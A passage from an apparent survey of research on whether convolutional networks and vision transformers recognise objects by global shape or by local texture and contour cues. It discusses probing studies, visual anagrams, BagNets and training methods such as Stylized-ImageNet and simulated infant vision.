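One possible reason is that the smooth blobs looked unnatural. To check this, the researchers combined random phases with typical amplitudes that carried no information about which animal it was. The networks again did better than on the smooth blobs, so the unfamiliar smoothness seems to have been part of the problem. But the two transformers did better still with the animal's own amplitudes. They can evidently get some information from how rough an edge is at each scale, even when the bumps are in the wrong places.

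Baker, Wilder and Elder call this information texture-like. It resembles the Gram matrices described earlier, which record the patterns in a picture but not their positions. A silhouette has no surface texture, but its edge can have a texture, and a network may partly rely on that texture when it classifies the silhouette correctly.

If a network does badly on edges that are too smooth, it may do badly on jagged edges for the same reason, whether or not it can recognize the shape they enclose.

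### CNNs that learn arrangements

Baker and colleagues suspected that CNNs would not learn the arrangement of parts if a local feature was enough to get the answer right. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, looked at what happens when local features are not enough. They trained CNNs on three sets of images: about 75,000 sketches of 125 kinds of object, about 37,000 colour photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and ImageNet. The animal photographs are full of texture, whereas the sketches have none.

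To test whether the arrangement of features mattered, researchers shuffled the positions in a network's feature maps. Shuffling the maps instead of the picture avoids the seams that appear when a photograph is cut up. The researchers first trained a base network whose features each covered only a small patch of the picture, for example 11 by 11 pixels, and then froze its weights. They then trained a second network that took the feature maps and could combine features from anywhere in the picture. They trained another copy of the second network on shuffled maps, using the same shuffle for every picture. If the second network collected features regardless of position, both copies should do equally well.

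On sketches, adding the second network to a base network with small patches greatly improved accuracy, though the gain was smaller when the maps were shuffled. On the animal photographs and ImageNet, it helped only a little, and with shuffled maps it didn't help at all. A second network of the same depth that couldn't combine neighbouring positions made little difference on any of the collections, so the extra layers alone don't explain the gains.

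Farahat and colleagues also shuffled the feature maps of networks trained on unshuffled ones. This hurt performance slightly on the animal photographs, more on ImageNet, and a great deal on the sketches. Swapping features only between neighbouring positions did much less damage, so the relations between more distant features must have mattered, and the networks were not failing simply because shuffled maps were unfamiliar.

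Shuffling affects some ImageNet labels much more than others. With the 11-pixel base network, some labels kept 91% of their F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, while others kept only 5%. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebra were among the labels that lost least, and water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart were among those that lost most. An ImageNet-trained CNN can therefore depend heavily on arrangement to identify a locomotive but hardly at all to identify a zebra.

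This contradicts the idea that CNNs only collect pieces of contour, but it doesn't show that they use the shape of a whole object. Shuffling features only 11 pixels wide destroys a locomotive's wheels as well as their positions relative to the chimney. Giving the base network patches wider than 47 pixels added little accuracy, even on sketches. A 47-pixel patch covers 4–5% of the picture, enough for a wheel or an ear but not for a locomotive.

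Another of their tests supports this. The researchers cropped each picture repeatedly, keeping 75% of its width and height each time, until the network could no longer name any of the crops. The network that could use the whole picture needed less of it than the networks limited to small patches did, and in some pictures it could identify a zebra from the face or a patch of stripes. It had learned to combine small features into medium-sized parts, and one such part was often enough to identify the object.

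Networks that recognize faces also suggest that CNNs can learn arrangements. All faces have the same parts, so the exact distances between them help to tell people apart. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* tested the effect of changing either the features of a face, for example by replacing its eyes or mouth, or the placement of those features. It measured how much the network's internal description of the face changed, and found that the description was sensitive to placement. As the paper notes, this differs from recognizing an outline. The placement of eyes and mouth is more like the positions of the windows in a house, which hardly matter for recognizing that it is a house.

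### The same sixteen pieces as a wolf and an elephant

The visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues come closer to testing the arrangement of a whole object. Each anagram is a painting of an animal cut into a 4-by-4 grid, and the same 16 squares can be rearranged to form a painting of another animal. One pair shows a wolf and an elephant.

An image generator produces both pictures at once. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a description of each picture. At every step, the program computes one correction that would make the current image more like a wolf. It then rearranges the squares and computes a second correction that would make that version more like an elephant. Finally, it moves the second correction back into the original order and combines the two, so that the finished squares fit both pictures.

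The test has 72 pairs of pictures and nine animals, and a model scores a point only if it names both animals in a pair. Random guessing would score on 1 pair in 81, or 1.2%. A model that ignored the order of the squares would never score, because it would give the same answer to both pictures in a pair.

| Model | How it learned | Both animals correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 | Labelled photographs, small patches only | 1–6% |
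| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 17% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 24% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with text | 78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Pictures with text | 78% |

The last four are vision transformers. The best of the 86 models scored nearly as well as people who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second. SigLIP and the ViT-B/16 have the same basic design and similar ImageNet accuracy (about 75% and 76%), but SigLIP named both animals more than three times as often. A high ImageNet score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses arrangement, and being a transformer doesn't guarantee it either.

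Shape bias is not a good guide to how well a network recognises global shape. The networks Doshi and colleagues tested included some trained on stylised photographs and others trained on pictures with small changes designed to mislead them. Both methods greatly increased shape bias on cue-conflict images but improved anagram scores little or not at all. Across all the models, shape bias accounted for about 41% of the variation in anagram scores.

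The scores may exaggerate how much the models differ in their use of arrangement, because every anagram is a black painting on a grey background. SigLIP learned from a huge collection of captioned images, which presumably included many paintings, while ResNet-50 learned from photographs. If ResNet-50 has trouble with painted animals in general, it will miss many pairs for that reason alone. Testing both models on ordinary paintings of the same nine animals in the same style, with no second animal hidden in the pieces, would help separate trouble with paintings from poor use of arrangement.

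Doshi and colleagues also examined the models' internal descriptions of the pictures. They compared two pictures made from the same squares, such as the wolf and the elephant, with two wolves made from different squares. In ResNet-50, the pictures with shared squares had more similar descriptions through the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, this was true only in the earlier layers. By the last layer, the descriptions of the two wolves were more similar, and sharing squares made no difference. The ResNet-50 result fits the idea that the network responds mainly to the pieces, although a network that simply failed to recognize painted wolves would produce a similar pattern.

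For DINOv2, the researchers could also test how far apart the relevant pieces were. When they limited each patch in one of the middle layers to information from patches up to two places away, the anagram score dropped sharply. When they blocked those nearby patches and left the distant ones, the score hardly changed. DINOv2 therefore needs to relate distant pieces of the picture.

But "distant" here can mean quite close. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, so two side by side span only an eighth of the picture's width. The squares of an anagram are 64 pixels wide before cropping, and a wolf's head may extend over several of them, so rearranging the squares splits up the head as well as the body. A model could solve many anagrams by recognizing heads, without relating them to legs or tails. The BagNets' low scores show that patches up to 33 pixels wide are not enough, but they don't show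 whether a view of the head would be.

### Which CNNs make no use of global shape

The 2018 paper concludes that deep CNNs have "no access to global object shapes". *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same line of work, concludes slightly more cautiously that they "seem to have no access" to global shape.

Neither wording is right for CNNs in general. The networks that Farahat and colleagues trained on sketches depended strongly on how features were arranged, and face-recognition networks are sensitive to the positions of eyes and mouths. The sketch-trained networks may still not use the outline of a whole object, but they had little need to, since medium-sized parts were enough to recognize most sketches. Nobody has shown that a CNN couldn't learn to use the whole outline if the task required it.

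The evidence supports the view that CNNs trained on ImageNet use the arrangement of small features within a part but make little use of the arrangement of parts within an object, so "no access" is too strong for them too. ResNet-50 named both animals in 12 of the 72 anagrams, compared with one to four for the BagNets. A network that ignored the order of the squares would have scored zero. Some ImageNet labels, such as the electric locomotive, also depend heavily on arrangement. The Frankensteins are the best evidence that these networks make little use of the arrangement of parts.

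The claim fits AlexNet and VGG-19 best, the two networks that Baker and colleagues studied most closely. Neither gave an answer that clearly required global shape. However, the direct tests relied mainly on six silhouettes and on drawings of two shapes, the circle and the square. The results show a strong tendency towards local shape in both networks, but they don't rule out some influence from global shape.

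Most of these experiments measured which label a network chose, which doesn't show whether it had "access" to global shape. VGG-19 might detect that a camel's head is in the wrong place and still label the image "camel", because the head and the hump affect its choice more than the head's position does.

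## Shape information that a network holds but does not use

A network's inner layers may contain usable shape information that other information outweighs when the network labels an object. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem.

They separate three questions: whether a network trained to recognize objects uses shape to choose its labels, whether training could make it do so, and which properties of shape its computations can extract at all. Their experiments address only the first. Geirhos and colleagues partly answered the second when they trained a ResNet-50 on stylised photographs and it learned to rely on shape. The third requires an analysis of the network's design. BagNet-33's design, for example, means that no training could make it register how two parts of a contour 100 pixels apart are arranged.

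### Reading a frozen network

To find out what an inner layer contains, researchers train a second, much simpler classifier on it, called a probe. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this with an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They froze the weights, so that nothing in the network could change. Then they ran cue-conflict images through it and recorded the activity of a late layer, which gives a list of numbers, a, for each image. The probe learned to name the category of the shape from this list alone:

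p = softmax(Wa + b)

Only W and b could change during this training. The researchers then tested the probe on images it had not trained on. They trained another probe in the same way to name the texture. The table compares the probes on the last convolutional layer with the networks' own answers. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

| | Own answer matches shape | Own answer matches texture | Probe names shape | Probe names texture |
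|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.3% | 32.1% | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.3% | 41.1% | 66.2% | 80.9% |

A probe could therefore identify the shape from AlexNet's activity four times as often as AlexNet's own answer matched the shape. This proves that the layer's activity differs between categories such as cats and knives in a way that a weighted sum can detect, but not that the output layer uses the difference. The probe learned its weights from images in which only shape predicted the label, whereas the output layer learned from photographs in which both shape and texture predicted it.

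The sizes of the training and test sets suggest that about three-quarters of the test images reused an object photograph from the training set with a different texture. If so, part of the probe's 66% for ResNet-50 may come from recognizing a particular cat rather than cats in general.

The score also depends on the kind of probe. Hermann and colleagues tried one that learns no weights and finds the images with the most similar activity. With a slightly different ResNet-50, 60.5% of the time it found images that matched only in texture, and 4.3% of the time images that matched only in shape. The network held shape information, but this made up a small part of what distinguished one image from another, and a probe needed learned weights to extract it.

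Probes read shape less accurately from the layers closest to the output, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that these layers remove shape information. In ResNet-50, accuracy dropped after a pooling step that averages each feature map over the whole image. Pooling leaves the probe with 2,048 numbers instead of about 100,000, which may explain part of the drop.

### When two cues predict the same label

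Even a network with random weights preserves much of the information in a picture, so a probe's score on a trained network is hard to interpret without an untrained network for comparison. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) gave an untrained AlexNet pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Probes on its last convolutional layer identified the large letter and the small ones with more than 60% accuracy, versus 4.3% for guessing.

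The main experiments used pictures of simple figures, such as triangles, in various textures and colours. Training AlexNet to name the shape made shape easier to read from the network than before training. Texture and colour generally became harder to read, but could still be read with above-chance accuracy.

In photographs, several cues usually predict the same label. Hermann and Lampinen imitated this by pairing each shape with a colour. Every triangle might be red, for example, and every trapezoid orange, so AlexNet could learn the labels from either cue. The pictures for the probes had randomly paired shapes and colours, so a probe could not use colour to predict shape.

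After this training, colour could be read almost perfectly from AlexNet. Although shape predicted every label perfectly, it was harder to read from two of the layers than before training. When the researchers paired shape with texture instead, shape was easier to read than texture, and texture was harder to read from the last convolutional layer than before training. In both pairings, the cue that was easier to read before training was also easier to read afterwards, and ResNet-50 showed the same order.

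We can learn little about ImageNet from shape's advantage over texture here, because ImageNet's shapes are far more varied than triangles. More generally, training can make a useful cue harder to find in a network when another cue predicts the label just as well.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested a small network on strings of 32 binary digits, which contained an easy cue and a hard one. A weighted sum of the digits could detect the easy cue. The hard cue depended on whether two digits differed, which no weighted sum can detect. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy cue even when the easy cue matched only 80% of the time.

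Probes could read the easy cue even when it was useless for predicting the label. They could read the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it, and a more powerful probe did hardly any better. Global shape is plausibly more like the hard cue, since it depends on how distant parts relate, not on any single part. If so, a network that doesn't use global shape may not contain it in a readable form, even if it contains plenty of unused local shape. However, these results come from a five-layer network reading binary digits and may not apply to an ImageNet classifier.

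### Shape units and object masks

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how many of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last stage respond to shape. They used style transfer to repaint each photograph with five textures, then compared each unit's activity for two versions of the same photograph. If a unit responds to shape, the two values should rise and fall together from one photograph to the next. From their correlation ρ, the researchers calculated a lower limit on the information that the two values share:

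mutual information ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²)

For texture, the method compared different objects repainted with the same texture. It assigned 349 units to shape, 692 to texture, and the remaining 1,007 to neither.

The method produces these counts by adding up the correlations and then using a softmax to divide all 2,048 units between shape, texture and a remainder. The researchers did not identify the units one by one, and the softmax always gives each category a share above zero. BagNet-9, whose receptive fields are 9 pixels wide, gets 276 shape units, just 73 fewer than ResNet-50. Most of ResNet-50's shape units may therefore respond to short pieces of edge, which also remain when the texture changes.

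Islam and colleagues also trained probes to draw the object's mask, which marks the pixels that belong to it. They trained a second set of probes to label each pixel as background or as one of 20 categories. The score for each class is the number of pixels that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the number in at least one of them. The table gives the average over the classes, as a percentage.

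| ResNet-50 | Mask | Mask with categories |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, frozen | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained for this task | 82.2 | 68.1 |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen; tested on repainted photographs | 45.7 | 8.5 |

A probe on the frozen ImageNet classifier produced masks almost as well as a network trained for that task. But a probe can build a mask patch by patch. If it labels fur as object and grass as background, the mask will have the outline of a bear even if nothing in the network represents that outline.

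Results on repainted photographs, which keep the shapes but lose the original textures, support this explanation. The mask score on these fell to 45.7, below the untrained network's score on ordinary photographs. Some of the drop may have occurred because the probe was trained on ordinary photographs and the repainted ones were unfamiliar.

Islam and colleagues take the gap between 45.7 and 8.5 as a sign that the network captures an object's shape without its category. However, the two scores are not directly comparable. If objects fill a quarter of the picture, a probe that marks everything as background scores 75 for the background and 0 for the object, an average of 37.5. Averaged over 21 classes, the same answer scores less than 4. The network did only slightly better than these baselines on either task.

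The results by layer show the difference between masks and categories more clearly. With a simpler probe and ordinary photographs, the mask score rose from 44.7 in the first stage to 70.8 in the fourth, then levelled off. The score with categories was only 33.9 in the fourth stage and rose to 50.9 in the fifth. An object's location therefore becomes readable at an earlier stage than its category.

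In another test, Islam and colleagues gave the probe only the units most closely tied to shape or only those most closely tied to texture. The texture units gave better results when the network had been trained on ImageNet, and the shape units gave better results when it had been trained on stylised photographs. This comes closer to measuring use, but by the probe rather than the classifier. To find out what the classifier uses, researchers would have to remove shape information from the layer and see whether the network's own labels change.

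Researchers can also make the probing test stricter. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes probes that are trained to separate objects from backgrounds in photographs, then tested without further training on pictures with randomly replaced textures. A probe that depends on texture should fail. *Semantic Apertures* (2026) likewise distinguishes between applying an existing probe to a new kind of picture and fitting a new one. A new probe can succeed much more easily because it can adapt to the peculiarities of the pictures.

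### Similar shapes and similar activity

A property can be easy to read from a layer and still account for only part of its activity. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tested this in DINOv3, a vision transformer, using drawings of a single face. Probes explained 92% of the variation in properties such as the face's position and size, compared with 39% for an untrained network. The properties, in turn, explained 47% of the variation in DINOv3's activity, compared with 34% for the untrained network. Training made the properties much easier to read but increased their share of the activity far less.

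Kubilius and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2016 between the information available in a network and how the network represents it. Even a model with a single layer of simple filters could learn to sort their nine invented shapes into spiky, smooth and cubic ones, but shapes that people find alike did not produce similar activity in the model.

They therefore measured similarity directly. They recorded a network's output for each picture, calculated how much the outputs differed for each pair of pictures, and correlated these differences with people's judgments. This method uses no probe, so a match can't come from something a probe has learned.

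One set contained 36 letters from six invented alphabets. The networks' measures of similarity between letters matched people's judgments as closely as the disagreements between people allowed. Another set contained 22 simple solids, each with two altered versions. One version changed a property that stays the same from nearly every viewpoint, such as whether the solid's axis is straight or curved. The other changed the solid only in degree, but usually altered the pixels more. People see the first kind of change as larger, and the networks' outputs matched this judgment more often than chance. The networks' mistakes tended to involve the curvature of the main axis, which people notice reliably. The axis belongs to the solid as a whole, so this weakness fits the other evidence that networks make little use of global shape.

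For 54 photographs of objects, the networks' correlations with people's judgments of shape were between 0.3 and 0.4. People disagreed with each other enough that no model could have done much better. The correlations were similar when the networks saw only silhouettes. But single-layer models did about as well, because objects with similar shapes in this set also had similar pixels.

These comparisons show that the networks' activity varies with shape in some of the ways that people's judgments do, even without texture. They don't show that the activity reflects global shape, since letters from one alphabet share the same kinds of stroke. Comparing similarities can also miss information that a network holds. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both the easy and the hard cue, and its pattern of similarities closely resembled that of a network trained on the easy cue alone. Lampinen,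 Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More*, describe such biases in representations as a key challenge for comparing models with brains.

### A ResNet-50 that matches people on silhouettes

The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues tested correctly named 54% of their 160 silhouettes. In Athreya and Malladi's *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a frozen ResNet-50 scored 73.8% on 80 of those silhouettes, with the same 16 categories. People who saw each of the 80 for a fifth of a second scored 71.9%.

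The 73.8% comes from giving each test silhouette the category of the nearest prototype, instead of using the network's output layer. A prototype is typically the average of the network's activity for a category's examples, and Athreya and Malladi formed theirs from the other 80 silhouettes, five per category. They don't report how accurate the network's own labels would have been, and their ResNet-50 may have been trained differently from the earlier one. But chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% interval for their result runs from 64% to 82%.

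A simple model shows how an output layer could fail where prototypes succeed. Suppose that the activity for a silhouette is

a = s + c + e

where s is the effect of any flat black figure on white, c depends on the category and e on the individual picture. The output layer gives label j the score wⱼ·a + bⱼ. This includes wⱼ·s, which is the same for every silhouette and may push a label such as "academic gown" ahead of the right one each time. The prototypes also contain s, so it cancels out when the probe measures the distance between a and a prototype. On this account, the output layer fails because silhouettes are unfamiliar, not because the layers before it have lost the contour.

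Silhouettes also suit this kind of probe because they do not differ in texture, so even weak contour information can determine which prototype is nearest. On cue-conflict images, by contrast, differences in texture dominated the distances between images.

The match with people is less impressive than it looks. The probe learned from five labelled silhouettes per category, while people had practised on ordinary photographs and seen only one example of the altered pictures. The network also matched people less closely than people matched each other in which silhouettes they got right. Its κ with people was 0.32, well above chance but below the average of 0.49 between two people.

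Athreya and Malladi argue that recognition in this test must depend on global shape, because a silhouette has no texture, inner detail or local appearance. But a silhouette keeps every local piece of its contour, and such pieces were enough for VGG-19 to recognize five of six silhouettes with rearranged parts. These pieces should be especially useful with the test's 16 categories, which include bicycles with round wheels, elephants with trunks and knives with long straight edges. If the prototypes come from the layer after ResNet-50's final pooling step, they record how strongly each feature occurs on average but not where. The arrangement of parts could then matter only if a single unit's receptive field covered those parts.

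Hermann and colleagues trained BagNet-17, which uses image patches only 17 pixels wide, on cue-conflict images. It learned to name shapes less well than textures, and they concluded that naming these shapes requires global features. But a single part of an object, such as a wheel or an ear, can be larger than 17 pixels, so the result may show only that very small patches are not enough.

Local pieces of contour could therefore account for most or all of the 73.8%. Testing the same prototypes on Frankenstein silhouettes would help settle this. If the probe classified a bear with its head above its hind legs as "bear" as often as an intact one, the arrangement of the two halves would contribute little. Repeating the test with BagNet-33 would show how much of the score requires patches wider than 33 pixels, and repeating it with an untrained ResNet-50 would show how much requires training.

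## Why ImageNet training favours local cues and what changes that

An ImageNet classifier can contain shape information that has little effect on the labels it assigns. The usual explanation is that training rewards any cue that predicts the label, and small patches of an ImageNet photograph predict it very well. A network that already recognizes brown bears by their fur gains little from learning how a bear's head, back and legs fit together.

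Once a network can recognise an object from one cue, training puts less pressure on it to learn others. If the network gives the correct label a probability of p, the error is −log p, and training pushes that label's score up with a strength of 1 − p. If the probability for a photo of a bear is 10%, the strength is 0.9. If fur alone raises the probability to 95%, the strength drops to 0.05, which leaves one-eighteenth as much pressure to learn anything else about bears.

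### What a network can learn from small patches

Brendel and Bethge built the BagNets in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) to test how well a classifier can label images using only small patches. They started from ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which cover a single position and so do not widen the receptive field. A BagNet scores all 1,000 labels for each patch separately, then averages the scores across the picture and applies softmax, so its answer depends on which patches the picture contains but not on where they are.

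In a comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, BagNets reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% with patches 9 pixels wide, 80.3% with 17 pixels and 86.4% with 33. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.9%. A 17-pixel patch covers only about 0.6% of the picture, yet the BagNet using patches of that size matched AlexNet. Being able to relate distant parts of the picture gave ResNet-50 only 6.5 points more than the BagNet with 33-pixel patches.

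The patches that counted most towards a label often showed something other than texture. The patches for the tench, a large fish, showed fingers against a green background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. Those for flamingos showed beaks, and those for bridegrooms showed the place where the suit meets the neck. A beak is a local shape, and a silhouette of a tench would not include the fingers because they are not part of the fish.

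Brendel and Bethge then looked for signs that ordinary networks work like BagNets. In a BagNet, hiding several well-separated patches lowers a label's score by exactly the sum of the drops from hiding each one alone. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks combined more information across distant patches.

They also scrambled photographs by generating new pictures with nearly the same Gram matrices, which record patterns but not positions. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although the scrambling made the task much harder for people. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge had reported in 2017 that CNNs can classify such pictures. The result may not extend to newer networks, because the method does not work with the feature maps of ResNets or DenseNets, and nobody fully understands why.

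### Training on repainted photographs

If networks rely on texture because it predicts the label, they should rely on it less when it stops doing so. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the surface of a painting. For each photograph, a program picks one of 79,434 paintings at random and runs both pictures through a network. It then adjusts each feature map F of the photograph:

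F′ = σₚ (F − μ)/σ + μₚ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the photograph's map, and μₚ and σₚ are those of the painting's map. The program then turns the adjusted maps back into a picture. The adjustment changes how strong a pattern is overall but not where it is strongest, so a bear keeps roughly the same outline while its fur turns into brushstrokes. The picture is still labelled "brown bear", and because the painting is chosen at random, the brushstrokes don't help to predict the label.

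The program is fast enough to repaint all of ImageNet. A different program made the cue-conflict images, so a network could not do well on them just by adapting to one kind of style transfer. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent.

| | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on repainted ones | Trained and tested on repainted ones | Trained on repainted ones, tested on photographs |
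|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

Training on repainted photographs raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture did not change, so the preference for texture must come largely from the training images.

BagNet-9 dropped from 70.0% to 10.0%, which shows that very small patches were no longer much use for classification. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that Stylized-ImageNet forces a network to combine information over long distances. But BagNet-33 still had the right label in its top five for nearly half the pictures, using patches that each cover about 2% of the picture. Beaks and wheels remain recognisable after the repainting, so a network can improve a good deal by learning local shapes. This would explain why similar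 training did little to improve performance on the visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues, which require a network to distinguish two arrangements of the same squares.

Geirhos and colleagues started from networks that had already trained on ordinary photographs, because this gave better results. Some of the 82.6% in the last column may therefore reflect that earlier training rather than how well features learned from repainted pictures transfer to ordinary photographs.

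Geirhos and colleagues also tested the retrained ResNet-50 on their silhouettes and edge maps, but report the results only in an appendix chart. The clearest evidence on line pictures still comes from Singer and colleagues, whose VGG-16 named many more drawings correctly after training on stylised photographs but remained far less accurate than people.

### Crops, colour and architecture

Repainting the training images in brushstrokes is an extreme remedy, and Hermann and colleagues looked for causes in ordinary training. To check whether CNNs find shape harder to learn than texture, they trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on pictures in which the two conflicted. They trained the networks to name the shape in some runs and the texture in others. On large letters made of small letters, both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet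 needed less data and less training for the large letter. A letter is much simpler than an animal, but CNNs evidently have no general difficulty learning patterns that extend across a picture.

One cause is random cropping. Standard training cuts a random piece from each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. A crop of a bear may show only its flank, but the label is still "brown bear". When Hermann and colleagues used a single crop from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and that of three other networks rose by 5 to 9 points. Accuracy on photographs fell, from 76.6% to 70.7% for ResNet-50.

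They then made simple changes to the training photographs, such as adding colour distortion, blur or noise. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it. ImageNet-Sketch is the collection of black-and-white drawings described earlier. Both accuracies are top-1.

| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | Photographs | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
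| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + more pictures altered | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Shape bias more than tripled without the use of any paintings, but the last two changes, which raised it by 13.5 points, did not improve the score on drawings. Colour distortion alone produced 5.7 of the 8.5 points gained between the first score on drawings and the best. It probably helps because the network learns to manage without reliable colours, and the drawings have no colour. The drawings do have inner lines and often shading, which silhouettes lack, so these scores don't show how well the network would classify silhouettes.

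Architecture mattered less. Hermann and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that replaces convolution with attention, which weights each neighbouring position according to what is there. Its shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system ranged from 14.9% to 36.7%. Among 16 networks with high ImageNet accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias, but all of them still classified by texture more often than by shape.

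ImageNet's labels are another possible cause of texture bias, because distinguishing 120 breeds of dog requires information about their coats. To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on tasks without labels, then froze the convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top. ResNet-50's shape bias was 21.9% after training with labels, 32.3% after learning to detect how far a picture had been turned, and 14.4% after learning to match altered copies of the same photograph. Detailed labels may contribute to texture bias, but networks develop it without them. Geirhos and colleagues also found a similar bias in a network trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, so it isn't specific to ImageNet.

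### Infant vision and silhouettes as training targets

More recent methods have raised shape bias further, though few papers on them report separate results for silhouettes or outlines. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated the development of human sight. A newborn's vision is blurred, almost colourless and insensitive to weak contrast. They altered the training photographs to simulate vision at increasing ages, from birth to 25 years, so the images became sharper and more colourful as training proceeded.

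For contrast, the program breaks each photograph down into waves of different widths and deletes all those weaker than a threshold:

T = Pβ(1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the strength of the strongest wave, C is contrast sensitivity at t months of age, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are constants. The threshold falls with age, so fainter detail gradually returns.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34%, and the strongest version of the new method gave 90%. A milder version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate on photographs than ordinary training, at 65.0% against 63.0%. In tests of a medium version, the contrast filter accounted for most of the increase in shape bias. It gave 73% by itself, compared with 41% for blur alone and 85% for all three changes together. Lu and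 colleagues explain that the strong waves mainly carry the large forms in a picture, while the weak ones carry texture.

The main tests of the infant-vision method did not include silhouettes or outlines, but one of them tests global shape more directly than a cue-conflict test does. It uses pictures of scenes, such as a forest or a medieval village, arranged to form the shape of a cat, a teapot or another object. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and one trained on repainted photographs named it in 14.3%. The strongest version of the infant-vision method reached 36.2%. Local cues help little in this test because a small patch of the picture shows only part of the scene. However, the hidden shape is also a coarse pattern covered in fine detail, and this network had trained on photographs without fine detail. It may be good at ignoring detail and still have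 trouble with a thin outline, which has no coarse pattern of light and dark.

In *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used silhouettes in training. A program extracts the silhouette of the main object in each photograph. An 18-layer ResNet turns the photographs and silhouettes into lists of numbers, and a second program groups the silhouettes' lists into clusters, whose centres serve as shape prototypes. Training moves each photograph's list towards the prototype for its silhouette and away from the other prototypes, alongside a standard task of matching altered copies of a photograph.

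Li and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet categories, then froze them and trained a simple classifier on top. After 100 passes through the photographs, the shape-trained network scored 70.2%, while the best of six standard methods scored 65.8%. After 400 passes, the shape-trained network scored 71.8% and the best standard method 77.2%. The shape-trained network's clusters matched the object categories increasingly well at first, then progressively worse, presumably because many things with similar outlines have different names. This supports the explanation that ImageNet training gives networks only a limited reason to learn shape. The best result, 78.0%, came from 100 passes with silhouettes followed by 300 with a standard method.

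Only the network trained with silhouettes throughout had a shape bias above 50%. It also did significantly better than the standard methods on average across 17 collections of unusual pictures, but that average can rise without any gain on silhouettes. Even a gain on silhouettes would be hard to interpret, because the network had trained on thousands of them and they were no longer unfamiliar.

### Wider pooling and language

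*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) includes tests on real silhouettes. The researchers took a 50-layer CNN trained on ImageNet and changed only its pooling step, which normally keeps the largest of several adjacent values. In their version, the values are two positions apart, so each step covers a wider area. They kept the original filters and trained a new final layer for each of six small image datasets. They compared this network with the unchanged one and with an earlier design that has widely spaced filters and was trained on ImageNet in that form.

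| Accuracy with a new final layer | Silhouettes | Sketches | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.9% | 54.5% | 71.5% |
| Wider pooling | 93.4% | 53.6% | 58.7% |
| Widely spaced filters | 95.0% | 57.6% | 45.0% |

Wider pooling added about seven correct answers on 1,400 silhouettes in 70 categories, too few to show that the network had begun to use global shape. Sawada and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards shape bias, but they did not give the network a cue-conflict test. The drop in accuracy on dog breeds could mean that the network used less texture, or only that its later filters no longer received the kind of input they had trained on. The network with widely spaced filters had no such mismatch and lost even more accuracy on dogs, which is better evidence that a wider view makes a network lose some fine detail.

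The ordinary network's 92.9% is more striking than either gain, because its filters had learned from photographs and it needed only a new final layer to sort silhouettes into 70 categories. The earlier layers must therefore have kept a good deal of information about contours, as Athreya and Malladi's prototypes also suggested.

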